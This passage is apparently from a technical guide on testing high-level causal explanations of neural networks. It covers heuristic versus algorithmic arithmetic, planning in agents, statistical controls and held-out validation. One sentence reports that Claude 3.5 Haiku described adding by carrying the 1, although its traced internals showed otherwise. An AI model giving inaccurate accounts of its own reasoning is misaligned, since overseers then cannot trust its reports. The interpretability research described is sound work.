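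McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the division into two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that both are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the candidate that appears in every set.

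In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the supposed Clock network had almost the same internal geometry as the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

Depending on the level of detail, the same network has either one algorithm or a separate voter for each circle. Before settling on several mechanisms, a researcher should check whether one coarser variable would cover them all. In the list task no single variable would, because position, name and pointer lead to different words once the test separates them. Adding voters also doesn't always improve the high-level model. If each new voter is right only on a small set of inputs, the high-level model starts to become a list of heuristics.

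## When the network relies on heuristics and has no compact algorithm to find

If a network relies on heuristics, a high-level model with a few familiar variables will keep getting middling scores, no matter how thoroughly researchers search the network for a site.

### Adding without a carry

Suppose a network adds two numbers below 100 with two rules. The first rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5, adds the results to get an estimate, and raises the scores of answers close to it. The second uses the last digits of the two numbers to look up the last digit of the sum, and raises the scores of all answers ending in that digit. The network outputs the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate.

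For 38 + 56, the estimate is 40 + 55 = 95 and the last digit is 4, so the output is 94. This method is always right because rounding changes each number by at most 2, which puts the true sum within 4 of the estimate. Every other number with the same last digit is at least 6 away from the estimate.

A researcher who expects schoolbook addition would look for a carry. In 38 + 56 the ones digits add up to 14, so the carry is 1. Copying a carry of 0 from another problem should lower the answer to 84. But the network has only two quantities to exchange:

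| Source | What the exchange copies | Network's answer | Prediction for the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 42 | Last digit | 93 | 84 |
| 21 + 42 | Estimate | 64 | 84 |
| 21 + 42 | Both | 63 | 84 |
| 41 + 42 | Estimate | 84 | 84 |

With 21 + 42 as the source, no exchange gives 84. With 41 + 42, exchanging the estimate gives 84, but only because that estimate happens to be lower by about the right amount. This happens in about one in fifteen random pairs where the carry should change from 1 to 0. Both sources have a carry of 0, so success depends on the size of the source numbers, which the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

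A real network would have many more rules, most of them covering only some inputs. No site would control the carry, and exchanges would succeed or fail depending on surface features of the numbers. Disrupting a rule would often produce a wrong answer that still fits the other rules. In this example, the answer without the last-digit rule could be any number near 95.

### Rules in arithmetic neurons

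Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reported such a "bag of heuristics" in the language models Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They gave the models problems like "226 − 68 =" and swapped activations between problems to find which parts affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of its performance.

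Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers listed patterns and matched a neuron to a pattern if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems that fit the pattern. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

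They then switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems a rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and the drop was smaller on problems it doesn't cover. A partial drop is expected, because several other rules still support the right answer. With no neurons switched off, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer, so these mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

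These experiments are good evidence that the neurons affect the model's answers to the problems their patterns suggest. They are weaker evidence that no algorithm exists. The researchers did not search for a subspace that encodes the sum or a carry, and a neuron that responds to even numbers could be part of a larger procedure. Nikankin and colleagues also note that all four models read several digits as one token, so a model that reads single digits might work differently.

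Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something close to the two-rule example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained more interpretable units to replace the model's neurons and traced how these units affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path produces a rough estimate that the sum is near 92. Another contains a lookup unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones and carried the 1, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

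The last digit in this model behaves like a variable. The same lookup unit is active when the model completes the year in some academic citations, where the year depends on the journal's volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the unit for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a hypothesis about the last digit could succeed where one about the carry fails. But they estimate that their tracing gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

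### When the rules turn out to share a formula

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different reading of the Llama evidence. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models in the 2024 experiments, on adding numbers and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" For the questions about months, weekdays and hours, DAS found each input just before the neurons of layer 18 with an IIA above 95%, and the result just after them with an IIA of about 100%.

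At that point the model computes an ordinary sum, even for questions about months. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Copying results from month questions into addition problems gave different numbers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. This difference is better evidence than the high IIA for the result, because a site that held only the final month could not have produced it.

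At layer 18, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons. Removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by one number: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 6 + 8 = 14, the group for 2 computes 0, and the groups for 5 and 10 both compute 4.

Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues listed also concern remainders, so the two studies may partly describe the same mechanism. The seemingly unrelated rules may be, at least in this layer, one formula applied with several divisors. This formula doesn't need a carry, because each group computes its remainder separately, which could explain why rotations failed to find a carry in this model. A researcher who had tested only for a carry might have concluded that the model relies on heuristics and missed a hypothesis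 that fits almost perfectly.

Feucht and colleagues probably missed some neurons for larger divisors. They also had to use values far above the natural ones when they changed the remainders directly to steer the answer. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, therefore describes the explanation as compelling but incomplete.

### Crude cues in newer models

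More recent open models still use heuristics. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Here 110 is the larger number but metres are the larger unit, so the two cues favour different answers.

They fitted simple formulas to each model's preference for one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the true difference in size explained 69% of the variation overall, but only 2% when the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller. Two yes/no cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% overall and 76% in these close comparisons. Unlike an account based on exact conversion, the cues predict the model's preferences where it often goes wrong.

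Sasaki and colleagues also used DAS to compare high-level models. One model has two variables, the difference between the logarithms of the numbers and the difference between the logarithms of the units. It scored higher at every reported layer than a model that first converts both quantities to a common unit. However, adding the two exact differences always gives the correct comparison, so the DAS result supports the choice of variables but can't show that the network combines them crudely. The evidence for that comes from the close comparisons.

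None of these experiments covers the internals of the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the neuron-level tests on models whose weights are private, so it is unclear whether those models add in the same way.

### Rules that use a represented board

Heuristics and well-defined variables can also occur in the same network. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves. Although it never sees a board, researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that editing this internal board made the network predict moves that were legal on the edited board. The simple linear version of this test worked only when the variables recorded whether a piece was "mine" or "yours", so a researcher who used only "black" and "white" would have seen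 a partial failure.

The steps from the board to the legal moves look more like a list of rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted short decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that a certain square is legal when there is a particular line of pieces along a diagonal.

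To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the square legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference shows that the neurons are specific to their patterns. But the network usually still gave the move some probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

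An interchange test could therefore succeed for the board but fail for every compact hypothesis about how the network uses it. The researcher could then keep the board as a variable and describe only the later step as a set of rules.

### Cached responses and planning in agents

For agents, the corresponding contrast is between cached responses and planning. An agent with cached responses reacts to features of the current situation with actions that earned reward in training. An agent that plans represents the world, predicts the results of possible actions, and chooses accordingly. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents through reward, has two matching types of method: model-based methods, which give the agent an explicit model of its environment, and model-free methods, which do not. However, a model-free agent does not necessarily have only cached responses.

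Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this inference in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them, even if it has no explicit world model.

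Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the plans read by the probes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still searching.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the internal plan followed the long route. When they altered the last layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When they altered the planned route of a box instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. They repeated part of the intervention at every step, so the change in route does not by itself prove that the agent plans.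 The evidence that it evaluates and revises its plans comes mainly from individual examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained more of the mechanism in another network with the same architecture. They found 59 channels, or layers of the network's internal map of the board, that hold future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

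The network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Cached responses to familiar boards are unlikely to explain this result.

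So model-free training can produce planning, and we can't tell from the training method alone which kind of computation an agent uses. Even this planner has a built-in heuristic, since its weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of agents generally learn to plan.

### Is a set of heuristics a causal model too?

One objection to this distinction is that a set of heuristics is itself a causal model, because each rule can be a variable and the definition of causal abstraction does not limit the number of variables. In the 38 + 56 example, a high-level model with variables for the estimate and the last digit would pass every test. Saying that the network has no algorithm would then mean only that it does not use the one the researcher had in mind.

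The objection is right about the definition. But the network is also a perfect causal model of itself, so a high score is easy to get if the description can be any length. A good description is much shorter than the network and makes correct predictions about new inputs.

The two-rule model predicts the answers to 10,000 problems using a rounding rule and a table of 100 last digits. It also predicts an answer to a new problem, 138 + 56. A table of all 10,000 answers would be equally accurate on the original problems but could not predict answers to new ones. A list of 3,200 neurons, each with its own pattern, falls somewhere between the two-rule model and the full table.

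A set of rules is compact if one formula generates them. "The remainder of the sum for divisor T" generates a family of rules, one for each value of T, and in Llama-3.1-8B the same family also explained questions about months. A rule such as "answers between 150 and 180" has to be listed separately. Heuristic accounts can also be compact by this standard, as the two cues for comparing quantities show. A long list may still be useful if it predicts particular errors, but it is little help in predicting what the network will do outside the range of inputs used to compile it.

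### Tests for heuristics

A low IIA could mean either that the network relies on heuristics or that it implements an algorithm nobody has thought of. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs tests for which they predict different results.

If the network relies on heuristics, removing one should mainly affect the inputs it covers, and the new wrong answers should still satisfy the remaining rules. The control inputs should be as similar as possible to the affected ones, like the Othello positions in which the same square was legal for a different reason. Selective damage is not enough to show that the network relies on heuristics, though. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved to neighbouring answers, even though those neurons belong to an orderly procedure. The test shows what a part does, but the researcher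 still has to find out whether one formula connects the parts. Later components may also compensate for a removal and hide its effect.

A general procedure for addition should still work on numbers larger than those in training, while rules tied to particular values should fail. But larger numbers also change the layout of the input, which could itself cause failure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these effects in small networks trained on two-digit sums. It tests them first on familiar values in a three-digit layout, then on real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and finally on sums with that carry. Failure on the first test would suggest that the layout is the problem, and failure only on the last would suggest that the carry is.

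Probes can add to this evidence. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examines a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each input from the model's activations, but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. The paper concludes that training had produced an orderly representation of numbers but no procedure for adding beyond the training range.

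A gradual decline in accuracy on longer problems does not prove that a network lacks a general algorithm. A network with a perfectly general algorithm that carried correctly 99% of the time would get a sum with 20 carries completely right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick et al., 2026) found that accuracy fell with the number of digits in all the frontier models tested. Misaligned digits and failed carries accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors looked mostly like independent random failures, which fits an unreliable general procedure at least as well as a set of narrow rules. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are not a guide to current accuracy.

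**Predicting the errors.** The most informative test is often to write down the wrong answers each account predicts before looking at the network's mistakes. Suppose the two-rule network rounded to the nearest ten instead of the nearest five. Of the 100 combinations of last digits, 21 would then give an answer that is off by ten, and another 10 would produce a tie. These errors look like carrying mistakes, but they occur on different problems from those of a network that drops every carry:

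| Problem | Correct answer | Network that drops carries | Network that rounds to tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 56 | 94 | 84 | 104 |
| 34 + 54 | 88 | 88 | 78 |
| 21 + 42 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

An error of ten is therefore not enough to show that a network has a carry variable. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied a model adding three numbers and inferred that most of its errors came from a wrong carry, because a probe trained to read the sum of the digits in a column was usually right even when the model's answer was wrong. That is evidence for something like a carry, but a poor estimate of the total could also change the result while leaving the column's own digits intact.

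*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a rule with more specific predictions, which is that a language model looks only one digit ahead when it adds. The model writes a number from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from digits it has not yet reached. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry. A model that looks no further than the tens cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. If the rule is right, errors in adding two numbers should be concentrated where the next column adds up to 9. A model that could follow any chain of carries should not be especially likely to fail there.

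Similar predictions could help explain why Dalton failed to control the carry in Olmo-3. Dalton notes that no earlier study had found a representation of addition that changes a digit and also updates the carry correctly. We would expect this if language models use heuristics, but also if they use remainders or if the searches have missed the carry. Sorting Olmo-3's wrong answers by which account predicts them would not require another search for a site.

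## Revising the high-level model without fitting it to the test

The earlier checks often suggest a repair to the high-level model, such as splitting a variable, adding a second mechanism or leaving out a group of inputs. Because the researcher chooses the repair to remove failures from the data at hand, IIA on that data will go up even if the new model describes the network no better than the old one.

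Adding a variable can raise the average score without improving the hypothesis. If a hypothesis has one variable with an IIA of 60%, and the researcher adds a copy of one input that passes every test, the average rises to 80%. Adding an exception raises the score by changing the prediction for only the inputs that failed. Dividing the inputs into groups raises it because most of the failures were in pairs from different groups, which the researcher no longer tests.

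Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss an exception of this kind, using a hypothetical network that compares objects almost perfectly but treats two particular objects as the same when they are different. Adding an exception for those two objects to the high-level model makes it fit the network exactly. They suggest that the original model, despite its imperfect fit, may still explain more because it is simpler and might predict better. The original model also lets us call the network's answer for those two objects a mistake, whereas the model with the exception treats that answer as part of the algorithm.

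### The best of many useless alignments

Suppose a researcher tries 40 useless alignments and scores each on 100 pairs. Each has a true IIA of 50%, but the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/100)). The best of the 40 scores is typically about 61%, a little over two standard deviations above the average. A single useless alignment has less than a 2% chance of scoring that high, so the result would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the other 39. With 1,000 pairs per alignment, the best score would be only about 53%.

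In a famous example of this problem from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a similar effect in a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for multiple tests would remove that result. But if several explanations fit the data equally well, a larger and more complex set of hypotheses also makes a false discovery more likely, and better error bars do not solve this.

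The simplest correction Asiaee describes divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 40 candidates and a total error of 5%, each interval gets 0.125%, and the Hoeffding margin on 1,000 independent pairs grows from ±4.3 to ±6.1 points. The number of candidates must include every layer, subspace size, random start and hypothesis whose score the researcher saw, even those dropped immediately. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the candidate with the best score and test it once on fresh pairs. A useless alignment will then score 50% on average, and no correction is necessary.

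### Groups that arise by chance

Searching for groups of inputs offers far more choices than searching for alignments. Suppose each pair among 1,000 inputs is linked at random with a probability of one half. There are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 of the inputs, and the chance that all 105 pairs in a given group are linked is 1/2¹⁰⁵, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³². We would therefore expect about 17 perfect buckets of 15 inputs, even though the links are random. The expected number of perfect buckets of 16 inputs is only 0.03, so the largest perfect bucket almost certainly has about 15.

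The size of a bucket that arises by chance depends on the graph. With 90% of the links present, the largest would have nearly 70 inputs. In a graph of 100 inputs with half the links present, it would have nine or ten, almost a tenth of the sample.

A researcher who studies such a bucket will probably find something its members have in common. Suppose the researcher checks 100 yes/no properties, each true of half of all inputs and independent of the others. On average, three or four of these properties will, by chance, have the same value in at least 12 of the bucket's 15 inputs.

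Comparing the bucket with random groups of the same size is too easy a test, because the researcher searched for the densest group but picked the others at random. The control has to repeat the search. The researcher can shuffle the links while keeping the number of links each input has, run the same bucket search on the shuffled graph, and record the size of the largest bucket. Keeping the number of links matters because some inputs may pass more often than others and could form a dense group for that reason alone. The control may not need many shuffles, since, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a result that beats all of 20 random controls has a p-value of 1/21, just below 5%.

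The shuffled graphs show how much structure to expect by chance, but an exchange with no effect can also produce clean buckets, as may have happened with the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. The researcher can work out the graph for such an exchange from the high-level model alone and run the search on it too. A real partition should do better than both controls and come with a rule or classifier that sorts new inputs correctly.

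### The cost of an added distinction

Even a real pattern may be too small to justify a more complicated model. One way to decide is to use the minimum description length principle from statistics, which is to choose the hypothesis that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

If the network has only two possible outputs, anyone who knows the hypothesis can reconstruct its outputs from a list of the failed tests. With n tests and a pass rate q, an efficient list takes about

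n · [−q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)]

bits. For 1,000 tests, this comes to 760 bits at an IIA of 78% and 436 bits at 91%. A revision that raises IIA from 78% to 91% therefore saves about 324 bits, and it is worth making only if the added structure takes fewer bits than that to describe. Some possible additions are:

| Added structure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One condition from a list of 1,000 candidates | 10 bits |
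| Four such conditions | 40 bits |
| A list of the 130 tests whose predictions change | 553 bits |
| A list assigning each of 1,000 inputs to one of two equal groups | 1,000 bits |

Both lists take more space to state than they save, even if they raise the score as much as a condition would. A condition such as "A and B both hold" takes little space because it covers many inputs at once, including inputs outside the sample.

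These bit counts are rough. A researcher who thinks of a condition after seeing the failures should count all the conditions that would have seemed equally natural, and nobody knows that number exactly. If a task has more than two possible outputs, the list of failures also has to record which wrong answer the network gave. With ten equally likely outputs, this adds about 3.2 bits per failure, and the same revision saves about 736 bits.

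The tests must also be close to independent, or they will exaggerate the saving. Testing all million ordered pairs of the same 1,000 inputs would appear to save 324,000 bits, enough to offset the bits needed to describe any list of groups.

### When several models fit the same network

Even if a revised model passes every test, other models may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic tasks and searched them exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two algorithms on a network with only six hidden neurons. Both reached an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to the neurons perfectly.

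Larger networks gave the search more places to find a match. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training. A richer task allows more exchanges that could distinguish the hypotheses. When the researchers trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Preferring simpler explanations did not single one out in these networks either. It is therefore unclear how common multiple explanations are in large language models, but an IIA of 100% does not show that an explanation is the only one.

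If several revised models survive, the researcher should look for an exchange for which they predict different outputs. If there is none, the researcher should report all the surviving models.

A slightly different sample can also lead to a different explanation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the inputs for three language tasks 100 times and repeated an automated search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56. For example, two circuits of 20 connections each would have to share about 14 to overlap this much. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

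The settings of the search could matter even more. On a task about completing a year with a later one, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that had only three in common but almost equal error rates, 19% and 20%. Two people who each used a different one of these settings would have described quite different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamplings is above 0.8. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of it may be noise that more data would remove. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem of guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

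The researcher can check revisions of a high-level model in the same way, by drawing many random halves of the revision data, repeating the search on each, and counting how often it leads to the same change. Halves are safer than the usual resampling with replacement, which can draw the same input more than once. An input always passes an exchange with its own copy, so duplicates make the buckets look denser than they are.

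### Separate data for fitting, revising and testing

The researcher should divide the inputs before the first alignment search:

| Data | Use | When to look at the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting set | Train the alignment map for each hypothesis | At any time |
| Revision set | Find failures, propose changes and choose a hypothesis | At any time |
| Final set | Score the chosen hypothesis once | After recording the result |

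The inputs need to be divided, not just the pairs. If a researcher splits the million ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs at random, nearly every input in the final pairs will also occur in the fitting pairs, so a flexible map can do better on the final pairs by memorising inputs. The final set also needs many inputs, because 1,000 inputs form only 500 pairs that share no input. This gives a margin of error of ±6.1 points, which 2,000 inputs would reduce to ±4.3.

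A final set chosen at random still resembles the other data. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a search trained on examples may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that more powerful searches increase this risk. The final set should therefore include whole kinds of input that the other sets lack, such as new names, wordings, list positions or currencies. The network has to do reasonably well on these inputs, or its mistakes will dominate the results.

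The final test should also include new kinds of exchange. If the researcher fitted a two-variable model by exchanging one variable at a time, the final test can exchange both at once, with values from two different sources. If all the fitting pairs changed a carry from 0 to 1, the final pairs can change it from 1 to 0. An alignment that works only by producing particular answers should do worse on these exchanges than one that locates the variables.

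A failure on a new kind of input may come from the alignment rather than the high-level model. To find out, the researcher can keep the model fixed, fit a new alignment to half of the new inputs and test it on the other half. If the new alignment passes, the network may be using the same algorithm on these inputs but representing the variable differently. Success after refitting is weaker evidence than success without it, and the new alignment needs the same controls as the old one.

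If the researcher changes the hypothesis because of something in the final set, that set becomes revision data, and the next version needs a new final set.

### Predictions to write down first

Before opening the final set, the researcher should write down what the revised model predicts and the old one does not. Take the network that stores the sum of two digits as a ones digit and a carry at separate sites. The original hypothesis had one variable for the whole sum, so it made no predictions about the carry site. The split model makes several:

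| Exchange | Prediction | Evidence against the split |
|---|---|---|
| The carry alone, when the carries differ | The answer changes by exactly 10 | The change depends on the ones digits |
| The carry alone, when the carries are equal | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
| A ones digit of 3 from one source and a carry of 1 from another | The answer is 13 | The answer follows only one of the sources |
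| The carry set to 0 for every input | Sums of 10 or more fall by 10 | Smaller sums change too |

Li and colleagues could run a similar test in their logic task, where the pattern of failures suggested that an early site carried only C and not the final answer. If so, a separate search for C should find it at that site, and theirs did. This result supports the revision better than the original buckets do, because the buckets suggested the revision.

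The researcher should also compare the revised model with others of similar complexity. If the revision adds a two-valued variable such as "x is greater than 5", the researcher can build 39 alternatives that each add a different one, such as "x is odd" or "y is greater than 3", and run the same search for each. The alternatives should have a similar share of informative pairs. If the revision were no better than the alternatives, it would have a one in 40 chance of scoring highest on the final set.

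It is best to compare the revised model with the old one by scoring both on the same pairs of base and source inputs and analysing the difference on each pair. Asiaee compared two reduced MNIST networks this way and estimated a difference of 3.3 points. The margin was ±6.7 points with the simple confidence sequence and ±1.6 with the one based on betting, so only the betting version could establish that the networks differed.

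The list of rivals depends on what the researcher can think of. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for one simple task, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two count them. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm and used them to check a method that compares two networks without a high-level model of either.

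To compare two networks, the method makes variants of one by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether that network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If its own variant is closer only about half the time, the two networks probably work the same way, and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

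Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the sentence about Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. If two networks appear to share a mechanism, a revised high-level model of one should also fit the other once the researcher has found the sites in the second network. If the revised model needs new exceptions to fit the second network, it was probably fitted to the first network's test data.

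### Predicting mistakes on new kinds of input

A good high-level model should also help predict what the network will do on ordinary inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, including the price question from the Alpaca study and the sentence about Mary and John.

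Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Take inputs that the network answers correctly, and use DAS to find the site of each high-level variable.
2. Given a new input, copy the variable's value from it into runs on several of the correctly answered inputs.
3. Count how often the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. A higher share suggests that its answer to the new input is right.

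The reasoning is that if the network has computed the variable properly for the new input, the value should also work in other contexts. The researchers compared this method with the network's confidence in its first few tokens, and with a probe trained to distinguish right from wrong answers using activations at the last token of the prompt. The results are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Price, familiar inputs | Price, new currency | Names, familiar inputs | Names from another language |
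|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Exchanging the variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of these methods on familiar price questions but little better than guessing once the currency changed. Someone who selected a method on familiar inputs alone would have picked the wrong one. The exchange method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs.

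The exchange method was less useful where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the high-level model describes how the network selects an option but not how it answers questions about law or algebra. The exchange method scored 0.785 on familiar MMLU questions, slightly below the 0.810 for the network's confidence. Confidence in the answer tokens also scored higher on longer versions of an instruction-following task, at 0.931 compared with 0.860 for the exchange method.

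Sites with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better on familiar inputs, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some early sites had high IIA and still predicted poorly on new kinds of input, probably because the network computes their variables whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers might prefer the site that predicts better when two sites have similar IIA.

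The same rule can help choose between revisions, and it counts against the trivial model. A site that holds the finished answer will pass it on whether it is right or wrong, so exchanges there cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The study used high-level models that other researchers had already tested. It shows that internal variables can predict behaviour on new inputs, but it did not test whether a revised model predicts better than the one it replaced.

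### When to stop, narrow the claim or abandon it

Every round of revision adds to the number of hypotheses tried, so it helps to set a limit on rounds in advance. The researcher can stop sooner if the score is within its margin of the ceiling, if the next change would use more bits than it saves, or if rules describing the failures in one half of the revision set do not predict those in the other half. In that last case, the remaining failures may be noise, or may follow a pattern too complicated to find with the available data.

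Some failures are better counted in the error rate than added to the high-level model as exceptions. To decide, the researcher can test inputs similar to the one that failed. For example, if the network mishandles two particular shapes, the researcher could test the same shapes in other sizes or colours. If those inputs fail in the same way, the high-level model is missing something. If they pass, an exception for the original input would do little more than record that one failure.

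Narrowing a claim to certain inputs makes sense if a rule picks them out without using their test results, and if new inputs that fit the rule also pass, including on informative pairs. For example, the claim could be narrowed to "The site carries the position for questions about the first three statements and the last one", but not to "The site carries the position for the 120 inputs in this bucket". The share of inputs covered should appear next to the score, since a narrower claim can be more faithful and still explain less of the network's behaviour.

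After narrowing a claim, researchers also need to compare it with its rivals again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that removing tests can never rule out a hypothesis that fits perfectly, and may allow others to fit perfectly too. A rival that failed only on the excluded inputs is possible again.

The researcher should abandon the hypothesis if its predictions fail on the final set, a new alignment doesn't help, and a positive control shows that the search can find variables of this kind. The researcher should also abandon it if a rival of similar complexity does clearly better on fresh pairs where their predictions differ, or if repeated revisions have left only exceptions and the trivial model.

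If a revision fails but the original high-level model holds up, the original may still be useful. Suppose a revision raises IIA from 78% to 91% on the revision set, but on the final set the revised model scores 79% and the original 78%. Nearly all of the gain came from fitting the revision data. The researcher should return to the original model, report its 78% and the inputs on which it fails, and collect new data before trying another revision.
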